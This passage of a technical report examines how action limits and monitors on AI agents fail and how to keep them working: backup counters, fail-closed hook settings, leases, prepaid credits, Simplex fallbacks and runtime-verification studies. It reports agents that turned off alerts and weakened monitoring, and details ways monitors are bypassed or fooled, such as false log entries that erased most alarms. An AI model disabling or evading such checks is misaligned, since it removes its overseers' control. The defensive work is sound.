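| Gateway | Calls that pass through it | File edits and commands on the agent's own computer | Run identifiers, settings | Refuses further calls |
| Provider's spending cap | Money | Cheap but harmful actions | Almost nothing, unless the harness sets the cap | Refuses further model requests |
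| Operating-system quotas | Processor time, memory, disk space or running processes | Work on other computers | The computer, the program that starts the agent | Blocks or ends processes |

A gateway is the closest substitute for the harness's counter, because it can count calls and refuse the 201st without help from the harness. A broken hook or a compaction would not affect its count. It still needs a run identifier to group the calls, and the harness usually supplies one. If the harness restarts and creates a new identifier, both counts restart at zero. The program that launches the job should therefore assign the identifier, and the harness should be unable to change it.

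A spending cap has the least in common with the harness. It also stops the loop completely, since an agent can't choose another action without its model. But it is a looser limit because the cost of a run varies. If an average tool call costs 2.5 cents in model use, the intended limit of 200 calls comes to $5. An operator might set the cap at $10 to avoid interrupting expensive but legitimate runs. If the action counter failed, the agent would make about 400 calls in 100 minutes before it stopped, instead of 200 in 50 minutes. That is still far fewer than the 1,920 calls it could make in eight hours without the cap.

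The cap has to cover a single run to work this way. A monthly cap on the whole account might not trigger for weeks, and when it did, it would stop every other agent on the account too. Automatic top-ups, like those that charged Albergotti $5 at a time, can keep a prepaid limit from stopping the spending.

Operating-system quotas cover some of the work that the other counters miss. A quota on processor time, for example, counts the time used by every program that a script starts. Quotas are a poor backup for an agent that mostly uses web services, because such an agent spends most of its time waiting and needs little processor time or disk space.

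For a limit of 200 tool calls, the gateway is usually the best second counter if most of the agent's actions go through it. A spending cap for each run is a useful third limit because it is simple to set and doesn't depend on counting calls. Neither covers an agent that mainly edits local files with a cheap model, but a separate process could count those file operations.

### When the two counts disagree

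The earlier reconciliation rule, which allows for calls in progress and waits for a second failed check, also works for two counters. The operator should compare counts only for tools that both counters cover, because some calls, such as local file edits, never pass through the gateway.

Two older systems responded to real disagreements between programs without having to determine which program was right. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the controls for the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310, which used two programs on separate processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself after a short delay, and the crew could still fly and land by backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

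An action limit can also respond before anyone knows which count is right. Suppose the limit is 200 calls, and the harness shows 40 calls while the gateway shows 120 for the same tools. The limit should use 120, which leaves the agent 80 calls instead of 160. If either counter can stop the agent, the higher count applies automatically. If the higher count is wrong, the result is a false stop. The software should also raise an alarm so someone can compare both counts with the full transcript.

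A majority vote among three counters can give the wrong answer if two of them share a fault. Suppose two counters use the same broken event stream and both report 40, while the third reports 120. The vote would accept 40 because two of the three counters reported it.

Comparing the counts also makes the second counter much more useful. Hauge and colleagues class a failure as detected if a comparison between instruments reveals it automatically. If regular comparisons expose every independent failure within minutes and repairs take about an hour, the independent part of the 0.016 almost disappears, leaving the 0.0084 from shared failures. A comparison can't reveal shared failures when both counts are wrong by the same amount, so the operator still needs proof tests.

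The engineer should leave the working counter on while repairing the other. Lundteigen and Rausand compare two ways of repairing a pair of devices when a repair takes a month. Disconnecting both devices adds 0.00146 to the unavailability, while disconnecting only the faulty one adds 0.000037, about 40 times less. Restarting the whole harness to fix one hook could have the same effect as disconnecting both counters.

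### Does different code fail differently?

Two counters that run the same code share its defects, but they may not fail at the same moment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite data from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in states that the two machines did not reach together. A second copy of a counter might survive a rare timing fault, but not a defect that appears in every run longer than 255 calls.

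Different code could protect against such defects. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, and the system compares or votes on their outputs. The simplest calculation of the benefit assumes that the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared their results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

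The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes, so what one group had learned doesn't fully explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

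Programmers who write action counters could make similar mistakes, such as forgetting to handle parallel calls or missing values. They may also receive the same faulty specification, such as one with "turns" in place of "tool calls".

Knight and Leveson limited their result to the problem they had tested. They said that the reliability of several versions "may not be as high as theory predicts", not that N-version programming is useless. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that the method could still be worth its cost. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports his claim that three ordinary versions with a two-of-three vote would be more reliable than one excellent version produced with the same effort. He also expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability rose.

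Knight and Leveson's own data partly support him. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that an average group of three programs with a two-of-three vote failed 19 times less often than an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates would imply an improvement of about 640 times. Shared faults therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit, but the remaining benefit was large.

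A second experiment, which tested 20 programs with simulated sensor faults under six sets of conditions, weakens Hatton's more general claim. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, and helped least under the conditions where the single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the conflicting results show that operators can't assume a fixed benefit. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (Pike, 2009) reports computer scientist Lui Sha's argument that, with limited time and money, one carefully made version is almost always better than three.

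Cost matters less for a counter because it is a small program. Language models have also made extra versions much cheaper to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. But a developer who gives the same model the same description twice may get the same mistake in both versions.

For an action limit, varying what the counters measure is probably more useful than varying their code. Littlewood and colleagues describe this approach in aircraft, which can carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles. A tool-call counter in the harness and a spending cap at the provider differ in a similar way. A defect in parsing tool calls could freeze the tool-call counter without affecting the spending cap, even if the same person wrote both.

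## What should happen to the agent when the monitor's state is unknown?

Two counters can still both stop working. When the harness then checks whether the next tool call is within the limit, it may get no usable answer because a counter has crashed, responded too late or returned unreadable data. The tool call goes ahead if the check fails open, and the harness blocks it if the check fails closed. The designer has to choose between these behaviors in advance, and can also limit how much an agent can do without a working monitor.

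### The case for each

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that software refuses access unless a rule permits it. They credit the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" argues that a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, so a user soon complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids something tends to let it through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The paper is about access to data, but the argument also fits action limits. If the counter that enforces a limit crashes and fails closed, it interrupts the agent at its next call. If it fails open, the agent keeps running and the counter can stay broken for weeks.

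The argument for failing open is that false stops needlessly interrupt work. *Design Decisions*, the documentation of a tool that scans AI prompts and responses for security problems, lists errors that cause the tool to let text through, including a missing settings file, an unreachable scanning service and a crash in the tool's own code. It describes scanning as "a guardrail, not a gate" and calls blocking a developer's work over infrastructure problems "unacceptable".

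Even rare errors add up over a long run. If one check in 1,000 fails temporarily, a run of 200 calls has an 18% chance of at least one failed check (1 - 0.999^200). If the harness retries each failed check once, and the second attempt fails independently, the chance that any check fails both times is about 1 in 5,000. A retry helps much less during an outage that lasts several minutes.

In July 2026, a Cursor user reported false stops unrelated to the agent's behaviour. According to *Agent Shell hard-locks*, an internal Cursor error intermittently prevented a hook from starting. The user had set the hook to fail closed, so Cursor blocked the agent's shell commands. The agent could still edit files but could not test its changes from the command line.

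An abrupt stop can also leave work half finished. Suppose an agent renames a field in a database and then updates the 12 programs that use it. If the harness stops the agent after the fifth program, the other seven stay broken, and letting the agent make seven more calls to update them would have done less harm.

People may also switch off a check that interrupts them too often. Claude Code users can't disable a single hook while keeping it in their settings. They can delete it or turn off all their hooks, so someone annoyed by one faulty hook might also turn off a working action counter. Administrators can install hooks that users can't disable.

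For an unattended agent, failing closed is usually the better default for an action limit, because nobody is there to notice if the limit stops working. The designer can reduce the resulting disruption with retries and a planned way to finish or undo work in progress.

### What current products do by default

When a hook script ends, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and 1 means a general failure. According to Anthropic's documentation of 7 November 2026, exit code 2 blocks the action, while for most events any other error code lets it proceed. If a developer follows the convention and writes the script to return 1 when the agent reaches its limit, the developer will see an error notice but the agent will continue.

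Claude Code users can change this with the setting `onFailure: "block"`, which requires version 2.1.295 or later. Cursor's *Hooks*, as of 4 September 2026, describes the same exit codes and a similar setting, `failClosed`, which is off by default. An earlier reply from Cursor in *beforeShellExecution hook* called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks.

The table shows what happens to a tool call that a command hook should have checked. "Proceeds" means the hook doesn't block the call, though other permission rules may still block it.

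| What happens to the hook | Default in Claude Code and Cursor | With `onFailure: "block"` or `failClosed: true` |
|---|---|---|
| It returns exit code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| It crashes or returns another error code | Proceeds | Blocked |
| It takes too long | Proceeds | Blocked |
| It returns an unreadable reply | Proceeds | Blocked |
| The program never tries to run it | Proceeds | Proceeds |
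| It works, but reads a frozen count of 40 | Proceeds | Proceeds |

The stricter setting would probably have exposed, at the first action, the fault behind the 6,865 missed hook invocations, because Claude Code tried to start those hooks and failed. In *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, the user had applied Cursor's version of the setting to a hook that should have blocked a file write. Cursor never called the hook, so the setting didn't help and the write went through.

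A hook can also fail without Cursor detecting it. On Windows, Cursor put an invisible character at the start of the data it sent to hooks, which prevented scripts from reading the data. If a script handles such an error by allowing the command, Cursor receives a valid response and detects no failure. A reply in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* suggests that this is why `failClosed` behaved inconsistently for one user.

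The defaults have exceptions that developers could easily miss:

- In Claude Code, exit code 2 from a hook on the "Stop" event sends the model back to work. A limit attached to that event could therefore prolong a run.
- On Windows without Git Bash, a command-line program, some failed Claude Code hooks block the call by default. They stop doing so once the user installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash.
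- Anthropic's toolkit for building agents blocks a tool call if a hook written as a function in the developer's own program takes too long.

An update can also reverse the behaviour. According to *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, Cursor 3.4.17 (built in May 2026) blocked actions when a hook returned an empty value (`null`), which earlier versions had treated as permission. Developers should set the failure behaviour explicitly and test it after each update.

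According to GitHub's documentation as of 25 November 2026, its Copilot agent treats an unreadable reply from a hook as no reply and applies the default behaviour. The cloud version already has permission to use every tool, so the call would presumably run. If a hook file contains one malformed entry, Copilot drops that entry, logs the problem and loads the rest. A typing error could therefore remove the action counter and leave the other hooks working.

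Cisco's DefenseClaw, a guard for Cursor, has one setting for whether it observes or acts and another for whether it fails open or closed. By default it only observes, so choosing "closed" may not block anything until the operator also sets it to act.

### Leases

Failing closed, or blocking the agent when a check fails, works only if the harness can tell that the check has failed. If the counter freezes at 40, below the limit, the harness treats that count as valid and allows the next call, whether it is set to fail open or closed. A lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it, can prevent this if renewal depends on checking that the counter still works.

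*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. In its example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a file. During that time the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to expire before accepting a change to the file. It doesn't have to find out whether the workstation has crashed or only lost its connection.

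For an action limit, the monitor could grant leases to the harness:

1. Every 30 seconds, the harness asks the monitor for a new lease.
2. The monitor compares the stored count with the transcript and the limit.
3. If the count is correct and below the limit, the monitor grants permission for the next 60 seconds.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks that its lease is still valid. If the lease has expired, the harness refuses the call.

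If the monitor crashes, the lease runs out within 60 seconds. An agent averaging 4 calls a minute would make about 4 more before then. The monitor also lets the lease run out if it finds the count stuck at 40 while the transcript grows. Neither case requires a stop order, which might get lost.

Shorter leases stop the agent sooner but need more frequent renewals, and the same considerations apply as in choosing a heartbeat timeout. Frequent renewals need not add much server traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's model, based on measurements of file use on one system, 10-second leases on unshared files produced 4.5% more server traffic than leases that never expired.

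Leases depend on clocks that run at roughly the right speed. If the harness's clock runs slow, the agent may continue after the lease has expired on the monitor's clock. If an operator then starts a replacement agent, both agents could edit the same files. The harness can allow for network delays by counting the 60 seconds from when it sent the request, which is before the monitor granted the lease. A monitor that has just restarted may have lost its record of the leases it granted before the crash. Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution is to wait for the longest lease to expire, which here would mean waiting a minute before allowing a replacement agent to start.

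A lease limits time but not the number of actions. The accounting agent made more than 250 calls a minute, so it could have made that many during a 60-second lease. A slow tool call that starts just before the lease expires will also keep running unless the harness ends it.

### Prepaid budgets

A prepaid budget limits the number of calls directly. If the limit is 200 calls, a separate service called the issuer gives the agent's harness credits in blocks of 20. Each call uses one credit, and the harness requests another block when it runs out. After ten blocks, the issuer refuses further requests.

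After the issuer dies, a prepaid budget fails open for at most 20 calls and then fails closed. For example, if the issuer dies after call 87, the harness has received five blocks of 20 credits and has 13 credits left, so the agent stops after call 100. The agent can make the full 20 calls only if the issuer dies just after supplying a new block.

A larger block lets the agent work through longer outages but also lets it make more calls while the issuer isn't working. The table assumes that calls are evenly spaced at 4 a minute, so a full run lasts 50 minutes, and that the outage begins at a random moment during the run. An outage during the last block doesn't interrupt the agent, because the harness needs no more credits.

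| Block size | Blocks needed for 200 calls | Most calls after the issuer dies | Chance that a 3-minute outage interrupts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | Over 99% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 54% |
| 50 | 4 | 50 | 18% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0% |

A harness that requests its next block when it still has 5 credits avoids waiting for the issuer, but it can then hold 25 credits. If eight sub-agents each hold a full block when the issuer fails, they can make 160 more calls in total. The whole run still can't exceed 200 calls, because the issuer never supplies more than 200 credits.

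These figures depend on every call using up a credit. If the harness tracks its own balance and the balance freezes at 13, the agent can keep making calls indefinitely. It is safer to number the credits and have a gateway collect one with each call and reject any number it has already accepted. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access something. A numbered credit is similar but works only once.

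Numbered credits also help if the issuer's own record freezes. Suppose the record freezes after credit 40, so the issuer keeps supplying credits 41 to 60 over and over. The gateway accepts each credit only once, so the agent stops after call 60. The gateway has to keep its list of used numbers through a restart, or it could accept old credits again.

### Actions that never ask for credit

Neither design limits actions that bypass the check, such as local file edits when a gateway collects the credits. If the hook that should request credits never starts, the agent can act without any. A restarted job may also receive another 200 credits if the harness gives it a new identifier.

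An operator can close some of these routes by giving the passwords for outside services only to the gateway. The agent then can't use those services without spending a credit, even if a hook breaks. Local files need a different control, such as running the agent in a sandbox where it can't change important files.

### Responses short of a full stop

When the monitor's state is unknown, the harness can restrict the agent without ending the run. The mildest restriction is a pause, where the harness starts no new calls and saves the agent's state so the agent can continue later. A pause suits a short network outage, but a long pause can hold up other people's work if the agent has locked a file or record they need.

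In read-only mode, the agent can look things up but can't change anything. The harness has to enforce this by refusing calls to tools that make changes, since a model may not follow an instruction to avoid them. Read-only mode also needs its own limit on time or spending, because reading can still be expensive. Albergotti's agent ran up its bill by reviewing the same data repeatedly, and read-only mode would not have stopped those charges.

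Letting the agent finish its current step avoids some half-finished work. The developer has to define the step in advance and limit how many calls it can include, or the agent could treat the whole job as one step. With a prepaid budget, the issuer could set aside 10 of the 200 credits for tools that complete or undo a change. In the database example, that would cover the seven remaining programs. The harness needs to hold these credits from the start, because it can't request them once the issuer has failed.

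The harness can also ask a person to approve each call. At 4 calls a minute, the person would have 15 seconds for each, so approval works best for the few calls with serious effects. Someone must also be available to respond. Copilot's cloud version treats a hook's request to ask the user as a refusal, because no user is there to answer. Cursor accepts "ask" as a reply from its general hook for tool calls but doesn't enforce it, so developers can't rely on that hook for approval.

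Refusing calls one at a time may not stop the agent, because the model can keep requesting tools and using paid model calls, as it can by default after reaching LangChain's tool-call limit. A Claude Code hook can instead stop the agent entirely. A sensible rule would be to refuse a few calls, in case the monitor recovers, and then stop the agent.

### Stops that stay in force

A latched stop stays in force until a person clears it. Without a latch, an agent could resume whenever a faulty monitor briefly recovers, or a retry program could restart it with a new allowance. The latch has to apply to the whole job and be stored outside the harness, so that neither a restart nor a new run removes it.

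If the software stores the latch as a file that means "stopped", deleting the file can let the agent start again. Requiring a file that means "may run" avoids this, because the agent stays stopped if the file is lost. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base decisions on permission.

Some interruptions don't need a latch. For example, if the monitor was unreachable for two minutes and the count still matches the transcript, the harness can safely resume by itself. If the count is wrong, a person should find out why before clearing the stop, because just resetting the counter could give the agent another 200 calls under the same broken limit.

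### Matching the response to the action

The harder an action is to reverse, the less an agent should do without a working monitor. These are reasonable starting points:

| Agent's actions | Example | Response when the monitor's state is unknown | When the agent may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Searching documents | Continue for up to 20 calls, then pause | Automatically, once the count matches the transcript |
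| Easy to reverse | Editing files that have saved earlier versions | Finish the current step, then pause | Automatically, once the count matches the transcript |
| Costly to reverse | Changing a shared database | Finish or undo the current step within a fixed number of calls, then allow only reading | After a person checks the database and the count |
| Impossible to reverse | Sending payments, emailing customers, deleting the only copy of a file | Refuse new actions immediately, except those a person approves one at a time | After a person clears a latched stop |

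Many agents have tools from several rows, so the operator should classify each tool separately. A coding agent could keep reading files while the harness blocks it from publishing the code. A tool such as a shell, which can do anything from listing files to deleting them, belongs in the last row unless the operator restricts which commands it accepts. Any new tool that nobody has classified also belongs in the last row.

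## Which safety-engineering practices carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

Practices that keep an action counter working, such as watchdogs, proof tests and backups that share few causes of failure, carry over to AI agents with few changes, because the counter is ordinary software even if the agent is not. Practices that depend on predicting what the agent will do, or on knowing how to make its situation safe, carry over less well.

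| Practice | What it assumes | Does this hold for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the protective system from the control system | The control system can't change the protective system | Only if the operator restricts the agent's access |
| Permits and time limits for disabling an alarm | Little can go wrong before the permit expires | Yes, if the permit also limits the number of calls |
| A simple controller that takes over from a complex one | The simple controller can always reach a safe state | For some tasks |
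| Checking actions against formal rules | The record contains the facts that the rules need | Often not |

### Separating protection from control

A chemical plant's control system keeps temperatures, levels and flows within their normal ranges. Its protective system acts, for example by closing a valve, only when a value becomes dangerous. IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in process plants, generally calls for the two to be separate enough that a fault in the control system can't disable the protective system. Separation can also keep the protective system simple enough to check thoroughly. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, name this benefit in their title.

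An agent's harness corresponds to a plant's control system, so a counter inside the harness is not separate from the system it checks. A counter in a gateway is closer to what a plant would use. But the agent may be able to alter even a separate counter. A plant's control system doesn't normally edit files, whereas an agent with a shell can change any file that its user account can change. It might delete the folder that holds the stored count while freeing disk space. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had reduced monitoring while doing coding work (Ghaffary, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, 2026).

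The operator therefore has to enforce the separation through permissions. The counter should run under an account whose password the agent doesn't have, preferably on a different computer. The agent's account may need to add entries to a log, but it should not be able to alter or delete them. An engineer can test this by logging in with the agent's permissions and checking that attempts to change a test copy of the count fail.

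### Permits for disabling an alarm

Plants sometimes have to disable an alarm, for example to repair its sensor. Many require a written permit that names the person responsible, explains how the plant will stay protected in the meantime and sets a time for restoring the alarm. This guards against mistakes like that of the MISO analyst who forgot to turn his program's timer back on before going to lunch.

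Permits suit agents well because software can enforce the expiry. Suppose an engineer wants one long run to exceed the usual limit of 200 calls. The permit could contain:

- **Scope:** this run only.
- **New ceiling:** 400 calls.
- **Expiry:** after two hours or at call 400, whichever comes first.
- **Other protection:** a spending cap of $12 for the run.
- **Approval:** a named person other than the one who asked, and never the agent.

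A time limit alone is less useful for an agent than in a plant, because an agent can do so much in a few hours. During a four-hour permit, an agent averaging 4 calls a minute would make 960 calls. The accounting agent that made more than 250 calls a minute could have made over 60,000. If the permit turns off the counter, something else has to limit the calls, such as a block of prepaid credits.

### How the Simplex architecture works

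Run-time assurance means monitoring a complex system while it operates and switching control to a simpler one before the complex system causes harm. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, slides from a project funded by the US Air Force's research laboratory, traces the project's work on aircraft back to Simplex. The industry standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to use run-time assurance in aircraft with functions too complex to certify by the usual methods.

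Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses two sorting programs to show how a system can tolerate faults in a component that engineers can't verify. Engineers have proved that the slow program is correct but can't prove it for the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, change or remove any. A short program then checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the system uses the slow one, so the final list is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

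A control system often can't check whether a command is correct, so the Simplex architecture checks whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them.

Suppose a driverless cart is moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second. A neural network drives it, and the safe controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Every tenth of a second, the system does the following:

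1. The neural network proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.
2. The monitor predicts the result. After a tenth of a second, the cart would be 1.01 metres closer to the wall and moving at 10.2 metres per second.
3. The monitor calculates how far the cart would then travel under braking, which is 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.4 metres.
4. If the wall is more than 1.01 + 10.4 = 11.4 metres away, the cart accelerates. Otherwise the safe controller brakes immediately, which takes 10 metres.

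The monitor allows the command to accelerate when the wall is 15 metres away. At 11 metres, the safe controller takes over and stops the cart one metre short of the wall. The monitor doesn't need to assess whether accelerating was a good idea.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the older Boeing 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby recommends the same arrangement for flight controls that adapt when an aircraft is damaged.

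Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part or the software connecting them, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. A frozen action counter fails the last requirement if the plan includes storage faults. Simplex reduces the amount of software that has to be reliable, but it doesn't remove the problem of a dead monitor.

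### What would take over from an agent?

Language models are hard to inspect, but this doesn't rule out Simplex. Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood et al., 2021) is designed for complex, unverified controllers and doesn't require access to their internal workings. Finding a simple controller that can take over an agent's job is a much harder problem.

Some specialised systems already have a validated fallback for their learned components. *GURU* (2026) describes an engineering and operations system in which learned agents work above validated algorithms, such as one that detects and avoids other aircraft, and a rules engine chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise bases its run-time protection on Simplex, for physical systems that contain learned components.

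A general-purpose agent has no equivalent of the brake that works in every situation. These are the main candidates:

| What takes over | When it works | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A stop | Unfinished work does no harm | The agent has renamed a database field but updated only 5 of the 12 programs that use it |
| A program that undoes the agent's changes | Every change is reversible | The agent has already emailed customers |
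| A fixed script that finishes the job | The job is routine | The job is open-ended research |
| A person | Someone is available and understands the task | The agent is working overnight |

If the fallback is an undo program, the Simplex rule allows an action only if the program could still restore the original state afterwards. Editing a file with saved earlier versions passes this test, but sending a payment doesn't, so the harness would block the payment or refer it to a person. Because the monitor checks each action as it is proposed, it needs only information about what each tool can do, not a prediction of the agent's later actions.

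A coding agent that works on a copy of a project, in a sandbox with no access to outside services, comes close to meeting Sha's requirements. The simple controller can delete the copy and leave the original untouched, so an action limit mainly controls cost. Once a person accepts the agent's changes into the real project, deleting the copy no longer undoes them.

The guarantees are weaker outside such cases. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that checks an agent's changes to cloud infrastructure before they take effect, but notes that the gate's interpretation of a change is still probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests the advice language models give for industrial plants, also uses an independent program to evaluate the model's proposals, but states that it does not offer the formal guarantees of a verified run-time assurance system.

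### Where the comparison breaks down

The cart's monitor works because physics determines where the cart will be a tenth of a second later. No comparable model predicts an agent's next tool call. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that a single layer of enforcement is inadequate because designers can't list all the ways an agent might fail. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers fault injection, watchdogs and Simplex relevant to agents, but says that how to adapt them is an open question because agents' failures come from faulty reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors.

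This objection is much stronger for the agent than for the counter that enforces its action limit. A hook that fails because of a space in a folder's name is an explicit software error, which engineers can reproduce, test for and fix. An action limit also doesn't require engineers to predict what the agent will do, since it stops the run at call 200 whatever the calls are.

Sha notes that the 747's control laws had been in use for over 25 years, whereas agent software can change every week. To be fairly confident that a counter fails less than once per 1,000 hours, an operator needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. If the counter changes weekly, no version runs for more than 168 hours on one agent. Eighteen agents could run for a total of 3,000 hours in a week, but if they all do similar jobs, they may never encounter the unusual condition that breaks the counter.

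The operator can instead keep the counter in a separate program that rarely changes, and update the agent as often as necessary. This follows the logic of Simplex, which relies on verifying the simple part. The operator still needs to run a test after each update, because a new harness might send tool calls in a format that the old counter doesn't recognise.

The level in a petrol tank is closely related to the danger of a spill, but the number of calls an agent has made is a much poorer measure of danger. An operator could give each tool a weight, such as 1 point for a search, 5 for editing a file and 100 for a payment. A ceiling of 200 points would allow 200 searches, 40 edits or 2 payments. These weights are still crude, because a $5 payment would use as many points as a $50,000 one. The total amount paid would be a better measure of that danger, and the operator could cap it separately.

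### Checking agents against formal rules

Runtime verification means checking a running program's actions against a precisely stated rule. The rule can be a simple limit, such as "no run makes more than 200 tool calls", or it can depend on the order of events, such as "never delete a file without earlier approval". *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that runtime verification suits language models because they are opaque, unpredictable and continually updated, which makes it impractical to prove their behaviour correct in advance.

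*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules of the second type. Each required approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or changing a device's settings. The paper applied the rules to recordings from two collections of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and STAC, without running any agents.

The rules flagged 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). At these AgentDojo rates, if 1 run in 100 were a successful attack, about 98% of the alarms would be false. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

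The false alarms occurred largely because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, including those the user had asked for. A more specific rule, which flagged bank transfers only when the payee did not appear in earlier account records, reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

The researchers also wrote an action limit that allowed at most two actions on a device within a moving six-hour window. It worked on a log they made up for the purpose, but they could not test it on the recorded attacks because those have no timestamps.

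*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested checks that run before an agent's action takes effect. The agents handled simulated airline bookings with tools that carried out any properly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The researchers added four gates, small programs that compared each proposed change with the database and the policy. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with different random seeds gave almost the same improvement.

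Nearly all the improvement came from the gate for cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. The baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. On one task, the agent kept attempting actions that a gate had blocked and never succeeded, so gates don't replace an action limit. The study covers only one type of work in which the gates helped, and the researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had designed them for.

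*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. It learns from recorded runs how often an agent moves from one situation to another. For example, when a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, the stove was on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, a probability of 17%. The monitor combines such probabilities to estimate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold.

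| Response in the household test | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent if its chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent if its chance of staying safe is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model if the agent's chance of staying safe is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the model preserved far more of the agent's work than stopping it at the same threshold, but a warning works only if the model heeds it. In a separate test on self-driving software, which didn't use a language model, the monitor raised no false alarms at a 30% threshold but raised one on every safe run at 70%.

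Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 recorded runs, but the formula they use, from Bazille and colleagues (2020), requires at least 185 to guarantee accuracy. The method also assumes that the next step depends only on the current situation, as the monitor describes it. An agent on its fiftieth attempt at a step would look the same as one on its first, unless the description included the number of attempts. The monitor doesn't keep learning during use, so a new version of the agent could make it inaccurate.

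### Did these studies test a broken monitor?

None of the three evaluations stopped or froze a monitor during a run to see whether anyone would notice. Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to fail open after a crash but didn't test this.

Kekatos and colleagues tested a monitor by corrupting the records it used. False entries removed 94% of its alarms about bank transfers and 99% of its alarms about emails. When they changed the monitor's rule to accept only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, the same false entries had no effect. The original and revised rules gave identical results on clean records, so an ordinary test would not have shown that the original was fragile.

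They also found a real fault in their own monitor. It treated tool names containing "ack", for "acknowledge", as approvals, which wrongly included tools for the messaging service Slack. The monitor still ran and produced plausible results despite the fault. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%, or by about 160 attacks.

The researchers ran the STAC test with four versions of the monitoring software, including one with a mathematically proven algorithm, and all four flagged 347 attacks. This is good evidence that the software applied the rules correctly. But all four used the same processed record of events, so comparing their results could not have revealed a mistake like the one with "ack".

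### Do regulators assume monitoring that doesn't exist?

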